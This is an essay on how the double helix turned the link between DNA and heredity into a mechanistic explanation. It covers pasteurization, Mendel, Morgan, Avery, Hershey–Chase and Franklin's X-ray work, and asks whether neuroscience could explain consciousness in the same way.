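# The double helix as a mechanistic explanation, and what it suggests for the science of consciousness

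## Correlation, cause and mechanism

James Watson and Francis Crick proposed in 1953 that DNA is a double helix. Geneticists already had strong evidence that DNA carries hereditary traits, but nobody could explain how a molecule might do this. The model suggested a mechanism in which each of DNA's two strands serves as the pattern for a new partner. Crick later turned to the brain, and he and others hoped to explain consciousness with the same strategy. They would first find out what in the brain accompanies consciousness, and then how it gives rise to consciousness.

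To judge whether the double helix turned a known association into an explanation, and whether a discovery about the brain could do the same for consciousness, we need to distinguish correlation, cause and mechanism, which are easy to confuse. Two things are correlated if they regularly go together. Showing that one makes a difference to the other usually takes an intervention, which means changing the first on purpose and observing the second. Even a successful intervention can leave people with no idea how the cause produces its effect, and explaining that requires finding the mechanism. Heated milk is a simple case in which these three discoveries were made separately.

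### Why heating milk prevents disease

In the early 1900s milk accounted for 25 percent of all disease outbreaks from infected food and contaminated water. The share is now below 1 percent, according to the Alabama Department of Public Health's *A Centennial of Safe Milk* (2024). Over roughly the same period dairies adopted pasteurization (briefly heating milk, then cooling it). By 1936 they were pasteurizing 98 percent of the cow's milk sold in major American cities, according to the University of Arizona's *Great Dairy Debate or Why We Pasteurize*. This correlation is on its own fairly weak evidence that pasteurization caused the decline, since refrigeration, water supplies and medicine were improving too. The Alabama department credits a uniform set of milk regulations that the US Public Health Service drew up in 1924.

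The merchant Nathan Straus came closer to an experiment when he began supplying pasteurized milk to an orphanage where 42 percent of the children were dying of tuberculosis and other diseases that milk can carry. Within a year the death rate was 28 percent, and it kept falling, according to *Milk for Strong Bones and Death* (2014) in the farming magazine On Pasture. This is better evidence of a cause, because Straus changed the milk and deaths then fell. But the account mentions no second orphanage that kept drinking raw milk, so something else that happened that year could have helped. Interventions also tend to change more than one thing at once. At the public depots where Straus sold pasteurized milk, mothers also got hygiene advice and free medical examinations for their children.

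Even if the orphanage figures had come from a perfect trial, they would show only that heating milk saves lives, not why. The death rates alone could not rule out that heat worked by making the milk easier to digest.

People had long known that heating made food safer. According to an article from McGill University, Louis Pasteur was the first to explain why, while working on wine and beer in the 1860s. He had seen fungi and other microbes in diseased wine under a microscope, according to the magazine Distillations. He concluded that living microbes start the chemical reactions that spoil a drink, and that heating works because it destroys them. The same explanation applies to milk once we know that the germs that cause tuberculosis and other diseases can live in it. Heat kills these germs, so they can't infect a child who drinks the milk.

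Knowing that heat makes milk safe by killing bacteria is more useful than knowing only that heat makes it safe. It explains why dairies today can heat milk either to 161°F for 15 seconds or to 280°F for 2 seconds, since both kill the harmful bacteria. It also suggests that heating will fail if new harmful bacteria get into the milk after it cools, or if the milk contains a poison that heat doesn't destroy.

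After the bird flu virus H5N1 recently turned up in American dairy cows, one study found remnants of virus particles in about 20 percent of pasteurized milk samples, as the American Society for Microbiology's *Raw Milk Microbiology* reports. Someone who knew only that heated milk had been safer in the past would not know what to make of this, but someone who knows how heating works will want to find out whether the virus can still infect anything. It cannot, because pasteurization kills it.

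### What counts as a mechanism

Pasteur's explanation describes a mechanism, which is a set of parts whose activities and organisation together produce some phenomenon. The phenomenon an explanation is meant to explain is its target (philosophers say "explanandum"). Here the target is the safety of heated milk.

Philosophers have tried to be more exact than this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science*, they have mostly tried to capture how scientists use the word, without laying down necessary and sufficient conditions. In one of the most cited attempts, *Thinking about Mechanisms*, Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000) say that mechanisms consist of entities and activities "organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting condition to a finishing one. Entities are things, and activities are what the things do. They include activities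 because a list of parts explains nothing by itself. It is not penicillin that makes pneumonia go away, they write, "but what the penicillin does." The copying of DNA is one of their two opening examples, with the helix and its chemical bases as entities and unwinding and bonding as activities.

Machamer and colleagues picture a mechanism as a chain, A→B→C, in which each arrow stands for an activity. If nobody can say what activity an arrow represents, the chain has a gap. Before Pasteur, for example, people knew that heating food made it safer, but not how. Machamer and colleagues call a description with such gaps a sketch. A sketch can still be valuable because it shows researchers where to look.

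Bechtel and Abrahamsen, in *Explanation* (2005), define a mechanism as "a structure performing a function" because of its parts, their operations and their organisation. Their example is the heart. Its four chambers contract and relax, its valves stop blood from running backwards, and these operations are timed and arranged so that blood moves through the body. The two definitions overlap a great deal. Bechtel and Abrahamsen worry that describing mechanisms in terms of a start and a finish makes them sound like production lines, when many respond continuously to the larger system around them. For consciousness, the more important difference is the word "function". If a mechanism by definition performs a function, then it matters whether consciousness is a function at all, and philosophers disagree about that.

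Both definitions are partly a reaction to an older view that explaining something means bringing it under a law. Bechtel and Abrahamsen give an example from cell chemistry. In the last phase of respiration, cells make at most three molecules of ATP (the molecule in which they store energy) for each unit of oxygen they use. One could call this a law, but it is only a very precise correlation, and it would not satisfy a biologist who wanted to know why the ratio holds. The explanation is that the main ATP-making step occurs three times in the sequence of reactions that ends by turning oxygen into water.

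A good test of whether a description of a mechanism goes far enough to explain its target is whether one can work out the target from the description of the parts. The usual account of the heart meets this test. "Given these contractions blood must flow through the arteries," writes the philosopher John Searle in *How to study consciousness scientifically* (1998), adding that we lack anything like this for the brain and consciousness. The account of heated milk meets it too, because if the disease needs living germs and heat kills them, one can work out that properly heated milk will not transmit the disease. The philosopher David Chalmers relies on much the same idea in *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness* (1995) when he writes that in a good physical explanation the functions of a system "fall out as an automatic consequence" of its internal details. Searle and Chalmers expect different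 results when the test is applied to consciousness, which suggests that the test itself does not favour either side.

However, "work out" should not mean "deduce in a formal argument". Bechtel and Abrahamsen point out that biologists seldom reason about mechanisms that way, and instead look at a diagram and imagine the parts moving, build a scale model or run a computer simulation. Imagination is the least reliable of these methods. In experiments by the psychologist Mary Hegarty, people predicting how a set of pulleys would behave reasoned about one pulley at a time, although real pulleys all turn together, and they found it much harder to reason backwards through the system than forwards. So if somebody cannot see how the target follows from a description of a complicated mechanism, the fault may lie with the person.

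A description can also pass the test and be false. Someone once proposed that nerves carry signals through internal vibrations. That would account for the signals, and Machamer and colleagues use it to show that an explanation can make a phenomenon intelligible without being correct. Experiments have to decide whether the mechanism is the real one. Machamer and colleagues add that what scientists find intelligible has changed over time and differs between fields. This is a reason not to treat a failure today as proof that an explanation is impossible, though it does not show that one will be found.

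### Applying the distinction to consciousness

The test is useful only once the target is clear, and "consciousness" has several meanings. Searle recommends starting with a common-sense definition, such as water as the clear liquid in lakes and rivers, and leaving the scientific definition, such as water as H₂O, for the end of the investigation. He defines consciousness roughly as the states of awareness or feeling that begin when a person wakes from dreamless sleep and continue until the person falls asleep again or otherwise becomes unconscious. This definition includes dreams. It doesn't require thinking about oneself or paying attention, since people can feel the shirt on their back without attending to it.

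Chalmers calls the same target "experience" and, borrowing a phrase from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, says there is something it is like to be in a conscious state. The redness of red, the sound of a clarinet and the feel of a pain are experiences. Experience is also commonly called phenomenal consciousness. Chalmers separates it from abilities that often go with it, such as telling stimuli apart, reporting one's mental states or deliberately controlling one's behaviour.

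Much of the research is a search for neural correlates of consciousness, or NCCs. An NCC is the smallest set of neural events that are jointly sufficient for a given experience, given ordinary background conditions such as blood flow. The definition comes from the neuroscientist Christof Koch, who worked with Crick for many years. In a January 2005 review of Koch's book *The Quest for Consciousness* in The New York Review of Books, Searle wrote that the project follows stages typical of the history of science. Researchers first look for correlations, then check whether the correlations are causal, and then try to form a theory of how the causal connection works. In the case of milk, some of these were achieved without the others. Searle judged that Koch's project dealt with the first two stages.

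*A Traditional Scientific Perspective on the Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness* (Mallatt, 2021) quotes Searle on what the causal check would involve. Researchers would test whether producing the NCC in an unconscious subject produces consciousness, and whether shutting down the NCC shuts down a subject's consciousness. In the same passage, Searle says of the third stage, the theory, that "we are a long way from reaching this step".

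The causal stage is already harder for consciousness than it was for milk. Straus could change the milk directly, but nobody can change an experience while leaving the brain alone, and this limits what an intervention can show. Baetu (2023), in *The Problem of Hard and Easy Problems*, discusses patients with blindsight, who have damage to the visual parts of the brain. They report seeing nothing in part of their visual field, yet they guess well when an experimenter makes them guess what is there. Without this prompting, they bump into things. The initial difference between these patients and other people is in brain activity, and the damage may have caused the loss of experience and the clumsiness separately, in which case neither explains the other. Baetu argues that such cases show that the brain makes a difference to experience, but not that experience makes a difference to behaviour.

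*What Is Consciousness?* (Harnad and Searle, 2005), an exchange that followed Searle's review, concerns whether the third stage can be reached at all. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad granted, for the sake of argument, that the causal stage could be completed. Suppose a certain pattern of brain activity always comes before anxiety, people feel anxious when it is present and not when it is absent, no other cause has been missed, and scientists can even explain what produces the pattern. Harnad held that it would still be a mystery how the pattern generates a feeling. If someone answers that anxiety warns the organism to be careful, one can ask why the warning has to be felt and not just transmitted.

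Searle replied by imagining a finished science of the brain, in which every mechanism is known in detail, precise laws state which neural events are necessary or sufficient for which feelings, and doctors use this knowledge every day. If that would not satisfy Harnad, Searle wrote, Harnad should say what would. Explanations eventually stop at theories that state how nature works.

The reply has some force, since no explanation goes on forever. But it leaves open what Searle's laws would look like. If they only listed which neural events go with which feelings, they would fail the test, like the ratio of ATP to oxygen before anyone knew the reactions behind it. Laws that let us see why those events must produce that feeling, as we can see why the heart's contractions must move blood, would pass the test and answer Harnad. Searle guessed in 1998 that a general theory of this second kind would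 remove the sense of mystery, though he called the guess speculation.

Philosophers have names for the problem Harnad raised. The explanatory gap, a term Chalmers credits to Joseph Levine, is the apparent lack of any account of why a given physical process should come with a given experience. Machamer and colleagues use the same term for any missing arrow in a mechanism, and much of the dispute over consciousness is about whether Levine's gap is just another missing arrow. The hard problem is Chalmers's name for the question of why experience accompanies the brain's functions at all. He contrasts it with the "easy" problems of explaining the functions themselves, which he thinks may well take neuroscientists a century or two.

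Those who expect the gap to close often bring up vitalism, a family of views on which living things depend on something beyond ordinary physics and chemistry. Searle observed in his reply to Harnad that it is hard today to recover the passion with which people once argued over it. Chalmers thinks the comparison with life fails because the vitalists doubted whether physical processes could perform the functions of living things.

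## What genetics had established before 1953

Before the double helix, geneticists had much more than a correlation between DNA and inherited traits. Over about ninety years they had found correlations, tested several of them by intervention, and worked out one mechanism, though it did not explain how a molecule can do what a gene does.

### Factors and chromosomes

In the 1860s the monk Gregor Mendel crossed yellow-seeded peas with green-seeded ones. All the offspring had yellow seeds. When he let these plants fertilise themselves, he got 6,022 yellow seeds and 2,001 green ones, a ratio of about three to one. Thomas Hunt Morgan, the American biologist who later did most to connect Mendel's results with the cell, wrote in *Heredity and Sex* (1913) that the clue to this ratio came in the next generation. The green peas produced only green peas. A third of the yellow peas produced only yellow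 ones, and the rest again produced yellow and green, three to one.

Mendel proposed that every plant has two copies of a "factor" for seed colour and passes on one of them at random. If Y is the yellow factor and y the green one, the first crosses all give Yy plants, which look yellow because Y masks y. When a Yy plant fertilises itself, four combinations are equally likely: YY, Yy, yY and yy. Three of them contain a Y and look yellow, which explains the ratio of three yellow to one green. One of those three is YY and can produce only yellow peas, which explains the ratio of one true-breeding yellow plant to two that are not.

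This reasoning does not depend on what a factor is. *The Roots of Bioinformatics* describes early genetics as purely instrumental, meaning that biologists used the gene (as they came to call the factor) to predict the results of crosses, whatever they believed about its physical basis. Mendel had found a very regular correlation between the traits of parents and their descendants, and had guessed that something hidden caused it.

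Other biologists rediscovered Mendel's work in 1900. By then, biologists had seen chromosomes, the threads that become visible in a cell's nucleus when the cell divides. Body cells have chromosomes in pairs, one from the mother and one from the father, while an egg or sperm has only one of each pair. Mendel's factors would have to behave in the same way. Sturtevant (1913), in *The linear arrangement of six sex-linked factors in Drosophila*, credited Walter Sutton with first pointing out this parallel in 1902, and added that Theodor Boveri had referred to a possible connection earlier that year.

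The parallel was a correlation between two sets of observations, one from counting peas and the other from looking through a microscope. Boveri came closer to an intervention by fertilising sea urchin eggs with two sperm at once. This left the embryos' cells with irregular assortments of chromosomes, and most of the embryos developed abnormally. According to *Celebrating 70 years of DNA discovery*, he found that the right combination of chromosomes mattered more than a particular number. So chromosomes differ from one another and an embryo needs the full set, but this did not yet show that chromosomes carry Mendel's factors.

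Morgan was among the doubters until 1910, when a male fruit fly with white eyes, instead of the normal red, appeared in one of his cultures. He mated it with a red-eyed female and then bred from their red-eyed offspring. Of more than 4,000 flies in the next generation, 782 had white eyes, all of them male.

Females have two X chromosomes, and males have one X and one Y. Suppose the factor for white eyes is on the X chromosome and the red factor masks it. The white-eyed male passes his X only to his daughters, who also get a red factor from their mother and so have red eyes. Half of the daughters' sons inherit the white factor and have white eyes, because they have no second X to mask it. The daughters' daughters all get a red factor from their father, so they have red eyes.

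According to the textbook *Heredity and Development*, Morgan at first treated the eye-colour factor as separate from the X chromosome, and had to assume that in certain males the red factor always went into the same sperm as the X. He made four predictions from this hypothesis and all four came true, although the hypothesis was false. Then he crossed a white-eyed female with a red-eyed male from an unrelated stock, and got red-eyed daughters and white-eyed sons. To save the hypothesis, he would have had to assume that every wild male carried a hidden white factor. Within a year he had switched to the simpler idea that the factor is part of the X.

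Even the simpler idea went slightly beyond the evidence. *Heredity and Development* notes that the factor might have belonged to some unknown structure in the cell that moved exactly as the X chromosome did. Calvin Bridges, who worked with Morgan, made this much less likely through a natural experiment. Sometimes a female's two X chromosomes fail to separate and an egg keeps both. His colleague Hermann Muller explained in *The Mechanism of Crossing-Over* (1916) that some offspring of such females inherited both sets of their mother's X-linked factors. An unknown structure carrying those factors would have had to fail to separate in the same eggs as the X chromosomes.

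In *Localization of the hereditary material in the germ cells* (1915), Morgan correctly argued that the known behaviour of chromosomes "suffices as a mechanism" to explain Mendel's law. The parts of this mechanism are paired chromosomes, and their activities are separating and coming together again at fertilisation. From these one can work out that a cross should give three yellow peas to one green. Geneticists therefore had a mechanism for Mendel's law almost forty years before the double helix.

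But that mechanism explained only how traits are distributed among offspring. Morgan took for granted that a chromosome carries something that can make an eye white, and that a cell can copy it. Whether a science has reached the stage of mechanism therefore depends on which phenomenon is being explained.

### How Sturtevant mapped genes without knowing what they were

If factors are parts of chromosomes, factors on the same chromosome should always be inherited together. Many must share one, since a fruit fly has only four pairs of chromosomes and Morgan's laboratory soon had dozens of mutant factors. But in 1906 William Bateson and R. C. Punnett had reported a cross in sweet peas, involving flower colour and pollen shape, that fitted neither this expectation nor Mendel's. Independent factors would have given each of the four combinations 25 percent of the time, and factors stuck to one chromosome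 would have given only the two parental combinations, at 50 percent each. *Heredity and Development* gives figures of 43.7 percent for each parental combination and 6.3 percent for each of the two new ones.

Morgan's answer was crossing over, in which the two chromosomes of a pair lie against each other when eggs and sperm form and can swap corresponding pieces. Two factors on the same chromosome usually stay together, but a swap sometimes separates them. If breaks can happen anywhere along the chromosome, the farther apart two factors are, the more often a break falls between them.

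Alfred Sturtevant, an undergraduate in Morgan's laboratory, realised in 1911 that this made it possible to measure distances. He took some of the laboratory's data home and, neglecting his homework, spent most of the night drawing the first genetic map. His unit of distance was one percent of offspring with a new combination of the two traits. These are some of the figures he published in 1913, all for factors on the X chromosome:

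| Traits | Flies with a new combination | Percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow body and white eyes | 214 of 21,736 | 1.0 |
| Yellow body and vermilion eyes | 1,464 of 4,551 | 32.2 |
| White eyes and vermilion eyes | 471 of 1,584 | 29.7 |
| White eyes and miniature wings | 2,062 of 6,116 | 33.7 |
| White eyes and rudimentary wings | 406 of 898 | 45.2 |
| Vermilion eyes and miniature wings | 17 of 573 | 3.0 |
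| Vermilion eyes and rudimentary wings | 109 of 405 | 26.9 |

("White eyes" here covers two eye-colour factors, white and eosin, that Sturtevant never saw separate and so put in the same place.)

White is 29.7 units from vermilion, and vermilion is 3.0 units from miniature. Miniature would be about 26.7 units from white if it lay between the other two, and about 32.7 if it lay beyond vermilion. Sturtevant measured 33.7, so the order must be white, vermilion, miniature. Yellow is 1.0 unit from white and farther from vermilion than white is, so white lies between yellow and vermilion. The distance from yellow to vermilion should then be 1.0 plus 29.7, or 30.7, and Sturtevant measured 32.2.

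The long distances fit less well. White to rudimentary should be 29.7 plus 26.9, or 56.6, but the measured figure is only 45.2. Sturtevant explained that if a chromosome breaks twice between two factors, the second swap undoes the first, so the fly shows no sign of either. Long distances therefore come out too short. He built his map by adding up the shorter distances, which put yellow at 0, white at 1.0, vermilion at 30.7, miniature at 33.7 and rudimentary at 57.6.

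Sturtevant warned that these might not be true relative distances, because a chromosome could break more easily in some places than in others. The distances seem to have been close to correct. *Non-uniform chromosomal SNP density biases sites of meiotic crossovers in Drosophila melanogaster* (2026) compared early map positions for genes in the central part of the X chromosome with those genes' positions in the fly's DNA. Plotted against each other, the two sets of positions fell almost exactly on a straight line, with an r² above 0.99, where 1 would be a perfect fit.

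Geneticists could map a gene's position by counting flies with different combinations of traits, without knowing what a gene was. In his 1934 Nobel lecture, Morgan said it made no difference to such experiments whether a gene was a material particle or a hypothetical unit. A more precise map would not have shown what genes were.

### Changing genes on purpose

Until the 1920s geneticists mostly had to wait for mutants to appear. Muller found a way to make them. In experiments he announced in 1927, he exposed male flies to X-rays and looked for new mutations in their descendants.

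One of Muller's methods made lethal mutations, the most common kind, easy to spot. He bred females with one X chromosome from an irradiated father and another carrying a factor known to kill any male that inherited it. If the X-rays had produced a new lethal factor on the first chromosome, the sons that inherited that chromosome died too, leaving no males in the bottle. Heavy doses raised the mutation rate to roughly 150 times normal, and the mutations were inherited like any others.

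Muller's X-ray experiments intervened on heredity, and by showing that radiation could damage genes, they made it hard to keep treating the gene as a mere accounting device. But X-rays pass through the whole cell and hit both protein and DNA. Since chromosomes contain both, Muller's results could not show which of them genes were made of.

The first sign that one could isolate the substance came from a study of pneumonia. Frederick Griffith, a British medical officer, was studying a bacterium with two forms. The "smooth" form has a sugar capsule and kills mice, while the "rough" form lacks the capsule and is harmless. Griffith reported in 1928 that mice survived injections of either heat-killed smooth bacteria or live rough bacteria. When he injected the two together, many of the mice died, and he found living smooth bacteria in their blood.

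Griffith's control injections of dead bacteria alone showed no sign that any smooth bacteria had survived the heating. He could also test whether the rough bacteria had simply gone back to an earlier smooth form, because the capsules come in several chemical types. He used rough bacteria descended from one type and dead smooth bacteria of another, and the living smooth bacteria he recovered had the capsule of the dead ones. Their descendants kept the new capsule. Something had passed from the dead cells to the living ones and altered their heredity. Griffith guessed that the living cells were using material from the dead ones to build their capsules.

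Oswald Avery, Colin MacLeod and Maclyn McCarty, at the Rockefeller Institute in New York, spent years trying to identify that something. Other researchers had already produced the change in a test tube, using an extract of the smooth bacteria instead of whole dead cells. Avery's group purified the extract, obtaining 10 to 25 milligrams of active material from 75 litres of culture, and published their results in 1944.

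Avery's group got their best evidence from enzymes that each break down one kind of molecule, which let them remove the candidates one at a time and see whether the extract could still transform bacteria. Enzymes that digest protein left the extract as active as before, and so did an enzyme that digests RNA, DNA's close chemical relative. Preparations that could break down known samples of DNA destroyed the activity. Chemical analysis was also consistent with DNA. The ratio of nitrogen to phosphorus in the purified material averaged 1.67, close to the 1.69 expected for DNA, and most proteins contain far too little phosphorus to come near this. The material was so potent that as little as 0.003 micrograms could transform bacteria, at a dilution of one part in 600 million.

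The biochemist Alfred Mirsky objected that the extract might still contain a percent or two of protein, too little for the tests to detect, and that this protein could be the active ingredient. The tiny dose does not rule this out, because if one percent of 0.003 micrograms was protein, that would still be hundreds of millions of protein molecules of ordinary size. Avery's group had acknowledged in their paper that traces of some other substance attached to the DNA might be responsible. Better experiments soon made the protein explanation less plausible. McCarty purified an enzyme specific to DNA and found that very small amounts of it abolished the activity, and by 1949 Rollin Hotchkiss had reduced the possible protein content to about 0.02 percent with no loss of potency.

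Alfred Hershey and Martha Chase studied the question using phages, viruses that infect bacteria. The phage they used consists almost entirely of protein and DNA. In some phages they labelled the protein with radioactive sulphur, which DNA lacks, and in others they labelled the DNA with radioactive phosphorus, which the protein lacks. They let the phages attach to bacteria, then ran the mixture in a kitchen blender to tear off whatever remained on the outside of the cells.

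The blender removed 75 to 80 percent of the sulphur from the infected bacteria but only 21 to 35 percent of the phosphorus. The bacteria still produced new phages as usual. The new phages contained 30 percent or more of the original phosphorus and less than 1 percent of the original sulphur.

The radioactive labels only showed where the protein and the DNA went. The blender made the experiment an intervention, because it tore away most of the protein and the infection continued. The blender separated protein from DNA much less cleanly than Avery's method had, since a fifth or more of the sulphur stayed with the bacteria. Hershey and Chase concluded cautiously that the phage's sulphur-containing protein probably had no role in multiplication after infection, and that DNA had some role. Their result still persuaded many biologists whom Avery's had not, partly because it agreed with his while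 using a different organism and a method with different weaknesses. Leftover protein might have explained either result, but it would have been an odd coincidence for both experiments to go wrong in the same direction.

Geneticists in 1952 therefore had good evidence that DNA was a cause of heredity in bacteria and phages, and not merely correlated with it. The evidence was less direct for the peas and flies with which genetics began, since nobody had changed a fly's eye color by giving it DNA. But biologists knew that chromosomes contain DNA, and that sperm have about half as much of it as body cells do, as one would expect of the material of heredity. They also knew that ultraviolet light causes the most mutations at about the wavelengths that DNA absorbs best, a clue they could not have gotten from experiments with X-rays. Someone could still reasonably have doubted that genes are made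 of DNA in all living things, but not that DNA can cause an inherited difference.

### What nobody could explain

Bateson saw the missing piece early but drew the wrong conclusion from it. His *Mendel's principles of heredity* (1902) included a translation of Mendel's papers and defended them to English readers, but he doubted that chromosomes carried the factors. He explained why in a 1916 review of *The Mechanism of Mendelian Heredity*, by Morgan's group, for the journal Science. Chromatin, the material of chromosomes, seemed nearly uniform under every available test, and Bateson could not believe that particles of it could confer the properties of life by their material nature alone. People now raise a similar objection in arguments about consciousness.

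Bateson had two complaints, one of which was about evidence. Rushton (2013), in *William Bateson and the chromosome theory of heredity*, writes that Bateson thought the experimental data were inadequate to support Morgan's theory. In a 1914 address in Melbourne, reprinted in Queen's University's *Bateson's Addresses*, he pointed out that closely related species can have chromosomes of quite different number, size and form, and that nobody could show consistent differences between the chromosomes of different tissues in one body. These were sensible worries for someone who expected visible differences between chromosomes to match visible differences between animals.

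Bateson also objected that he could not see a mechanism. In the same address he said it seemed unlikely that the factors were "in any simple or literal sense material particles", and that he suspected their properties depended on "some phenomenon of arrangement". With hindsight, arrangement was a surprisingly good guess, because particles that look alike in bulk can still be in different orders. But Bateson was thinking of the vortices and waves of the physics of his youth, and he never managed to turn them into a theory.

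More evidence dealt with Bateson's first complaint. By 1921, when he travelled to America and saw the work of Morgan's laboratory for himself, his objections had largely gone, and according to Rushton he reluctantly accepted that chromosomes carry the genetic factors from one generation to the next. But the experiments did not show how chromosomes did this, and the chromosome theory still gave him no mechanism for the things he was studying, such as plants with patches of different colours. He was still looking for a general theory of heredity and development when he died in 1926.

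That December, at a scientific meeting in Toronto, Muller set out what a gene has to be able to do. It has to bring about the production of another gene like itself. Other chemical processes also make more of what drives them, as when a flame starts new flames. Muller was more struck that a gene can change and then make copies of the changed version. A flame turned green with copper salts does not pass on its color unless the copper is passed on too, but a white-eye mutation persists generation after generation. Evolution depends on this ability, because without it a useful mutation would disappear with the individual that had it.

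Muller had made it much clearer what a mechanism would have to do, though he had not described one. Any proposed structure for the gene would have to let it copy itself, and the copying would have to work equally well for a great many versions of the gene, including ones that had never existed before. This rules out, for example, separate machinery made in advance for copying each gene, because none would exist for a new mutation.

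In *What Is Life?* (1944), the physicist Erwin Schrödinger argued that an account of the gene must also explain its stability. He noted that a gene can stay the same for centuries in warm bodies, where molecules constantly jostle each other. Earlier X-ray experiments suggested that a gene might contain only about a thousand atoms, too few for random motions to average out. He concluded that strong chemical bonds must hold a gene together, as they do a crystal.

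An ordinary crystal is too monotonous to specify an organism, because it repeats one small pattern, like wallpaper. Schrödinger therefore proposed that the gene was an "aperiodic crystal", a solid in which the atoms have fixed places but the pattern does not repeat. He used Morse code to show that such a crystal would not need many kinds of parts. Dots and dashes in groups of up to four give 30 combinations (2 + 4 + 8 + 16), which is enough for the alphabet. A small gene could likewise specify a great deal, provided its parts could come in any order. Schrödinger did not work out how such a crystal would be copied, and he thought it was probably a protein.

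Most biologists would also have guessed that genes were made of protein, because DNA looked too simple. It has four kinds of unit, which differ only in their base (adenine, guanine, cytosine or thymine), while proteins are made of about twenty kinds of amino acid. The chemist Phoebus Levene and others had also found the four bases in roughly equal amounts, which led to the tetranucleotide hypothesis that DNA is a fixed group of the four units, repeated along the whole molecule.

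If DNA repeated one group of four different units, there could be at most 24 different molecules of any given length, because four units can be put in order in only 24 ways. If the units can come in any order, a chain of just ten has 4¹⁰, or more than a million, possible versions. The belief that the units repeated made it hard to see how DNA could carry genetic information. Their small number was not the problem, since Schrödinger's example of a code had used only two signs. Bateson had a similar difficulty with chromatin, which looked too uniform to carry the differences between living things.

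The hypothesis helps explain why people resisted Avery's results for so long. If DNA was the same everywhere, it was reasonable to look for a trace of protein that could account for them. Avery's group wrote that if their result held up, nucleic acids must be biologically specific in some way that chemistry had yet to explain. By about 1950 the biochemist Erwin Chargaff had found that the proportions of the four bases vary between species, which would be impossible if DNA were a repeating group of the four. DNA could therefore have a complicated sequence, but nobody could yet explain how a cell might copy such a sequence, or why it would copy a mistake just as faithfully.

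## How the double helix explained copying

The explanation of copying turned out to depend on which parts of DNA hold the molecule together. By 1952 chemists knew that a DNA chain has a backbone of alternating sugars and phosphate groups (a phosphorus atom surrounded by oxygen atoms), with one of the four bases attached to each sugar. But nobody knew how many chains a molecule contained, or whether the bases pointed inwards or outwards. Most of the evidence on these questions came from X-rays.

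### What the X-rays showed

When a beam of X-rays passes through a crystal, the regularly spaced atoms scatter it into a pattern of spots on a film. Crystallographers cannot calculate the structure directly from the spots, because the film records how strong each scattered wave is but not where its peaks and troughs fall. DNA is harder still because it forms fibres, in which the long molecules lie side by side but do not all face the same way. Researchers can instead build a model that obeys the rules of chemistry, work out what pattern it would produce and compare that with the film. A bad fit shows that the model is wrong, but even when the fit is good, another model might fit equally well.

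At King's College London, Maurice Wilkins found a way to draw uniform fibres from a gel of unusually well-preserved DNA. In 1950 he and a graduate student, Raymond Gosling, got the first clear X-ray pattern from them. Rosalind Franklin, a physical chemist, arrived in January 1951 to work on the X-rays. Aaron Klug, who later worked with Franklin on viruses, drew on her notebooks for *The Discovery of the DNA Double Helix*. He reports that the head of the laboratory had told her in a letter that only she and Gosling would do this work for the time being. Wilkins did not see the letter, and he and Franklin were soon on bad terms.

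Franklin controlled the moisture in her camera and discovered that DNA has two forms. *The Structure of Sodium Thymonucleate Fibres* (Franklin and Gosling, 1953) describes a highly ordered form A, photographed at 75 percent humidity, and a wetter form B, photographed at 92 percent. When a fibre changes from A to B, it gets about a quarter longer, and its structure repeats every 34 ångströms instead of every 28 (an ångström, or Å, is a ten-millionth of a millimetre). Earlier researchers had mostly photographed mixtures of the two forms without realising it.

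The pictures of form B contain a cross of streaks, the pattern a helix produces. The spacing of the streaks corresponds to 34 Å for one full turn. A strong spot farther out corresponds to 3.4 Å, the distance between the flat, stacked bases, so each turn contains ten bases. Franklin worked out from how the molecules packed together in form A that they were roughly cylinders about 20 Å across, and from the density that each probably contained two or three chains. Wilkins found similar patterns in sperm heads and phages, so the structure was unlikely to be a result of extracting DNA from cells.

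Franklin also used water to work out which parts were on the outside. Phosphate groups attract water, and the fibres quickly took up a lot of it and lost it just as easily, so water must reach the phosphates without taking the molecule apart. Other chemists had found that acids and alkalis react readily with the phosphates in dissolved DNA, but react with certain groups on the bases only when the solution is fairly acidic or very alkaline. Those groups can form hydrogen bonds, which are weak attractions between a hydrogen atom in one group and an oxygen or nitrogen atom in another. Franklin and Gosling inferred that the phosphates face outwards and the bases face inwards, where hydrogen bonds link them. Franklin had already reached part of this conclusion in *Molecular Structure of DNA* (1951), which described a helix of two, three or four chains with the phosphates near the outside.

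Another important clue was the symmetry of form A, which crystallographers call C2. Franklin had established it by November 1951 but did not see what it implied. A crystal with this symmetry looks the same after half a turn about a certain axis, which in DNA lies at right angles to the fibre. This turns the molecule upside down, so if it also swaps the two chains, they must run in opposite directions. (A DNA chain has a direction because each phosphate links one part of a sugar to a different part of the next.) Crick understood what the symmetry implied because the haemoglobin crystals he was studying for his doctorate had the same symmetry.

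### Two models with the phosphates in the middle

Watson heard Franklin describe her results at a colloquium in November 1951. He took what he remembered back to Crick in Cambridge, and within a week they had built a model with three chains, the phosphates in the middle and the bases pointing outwards. Phosphates are negatively charged and repel each other, so Watson and Crick put positive ions between them. When the King's group came to see the model, Franklin asked where the water was, and the two men told her there wasn't any. Watson had misunderstood the figure she gave for water content in her talk. Lawrence Bragg, who ran the Cambridge laboratory, then forbade Watson and Crick to do any more work on DNA.

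Linus Pauling, the leading chemist of the time, made a similar mistake a year later. In *A Proposed Structure for the Nucleic Acids* (1953), he and his colleague Robert Corey proposed three intertwined chains with the phosphates at the core, arguing that the bases and sugars were the wrong shape to pack there. They calculated the number of chains from DNA's density and X-ray photographs from 1938, but the historian Robert Olby says the calculation was wrong. Pauling and Corey added hydrogen atoms to the phosphates to keep them from repelling each other.

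In *A Structure for Deoxyribose Nucleic Acid* (1953), Watson and Crick objected that the DNA in the fibres is a salt and lacks the acidic hydrogen atoms in Pauling and Corey's model, so it was unclear what would hold the model's phosphate core together. Some of the atoms also seemed too close together. Franklin and Gosling objected that DNA could hardly swell and dissolve in water if its phosphates formed a dense core.

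Even if Pauling and Corey's structure had been correct, it would not have explained how genes are copied. They argued that it could account for genetic differences, because the bases could come in many orders and faced outwards, where they could interact with other molecules. But the bases on one chain have no effect on the bases on the other two. 3DNA, a program for modelling nucleic acids, can build the structure with any bases the user likes, and one example on its website has only adenine on one chain, only cytosine on another and only guanine on the third. If a cell pulled these chains apart, nothing about the structure would suggest how to make a new copy of any of them. The 1951 model had the same problem.

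### How the bases pair

Pauling's manuscript reached Cambridge in late January 1953. Bragg, an old rival of Pauling's, let Watson and Crick go back to work. Watson began building a model with two chains that ran in the same direction, which crowded the sugars together. Crick inferred from the C2 symmetry that the chains should run in opposite directions, with ten bases per turn on each. He therefore doubled the twist between neighboring bases from 18° to 36°, and the backbone became easier to build.

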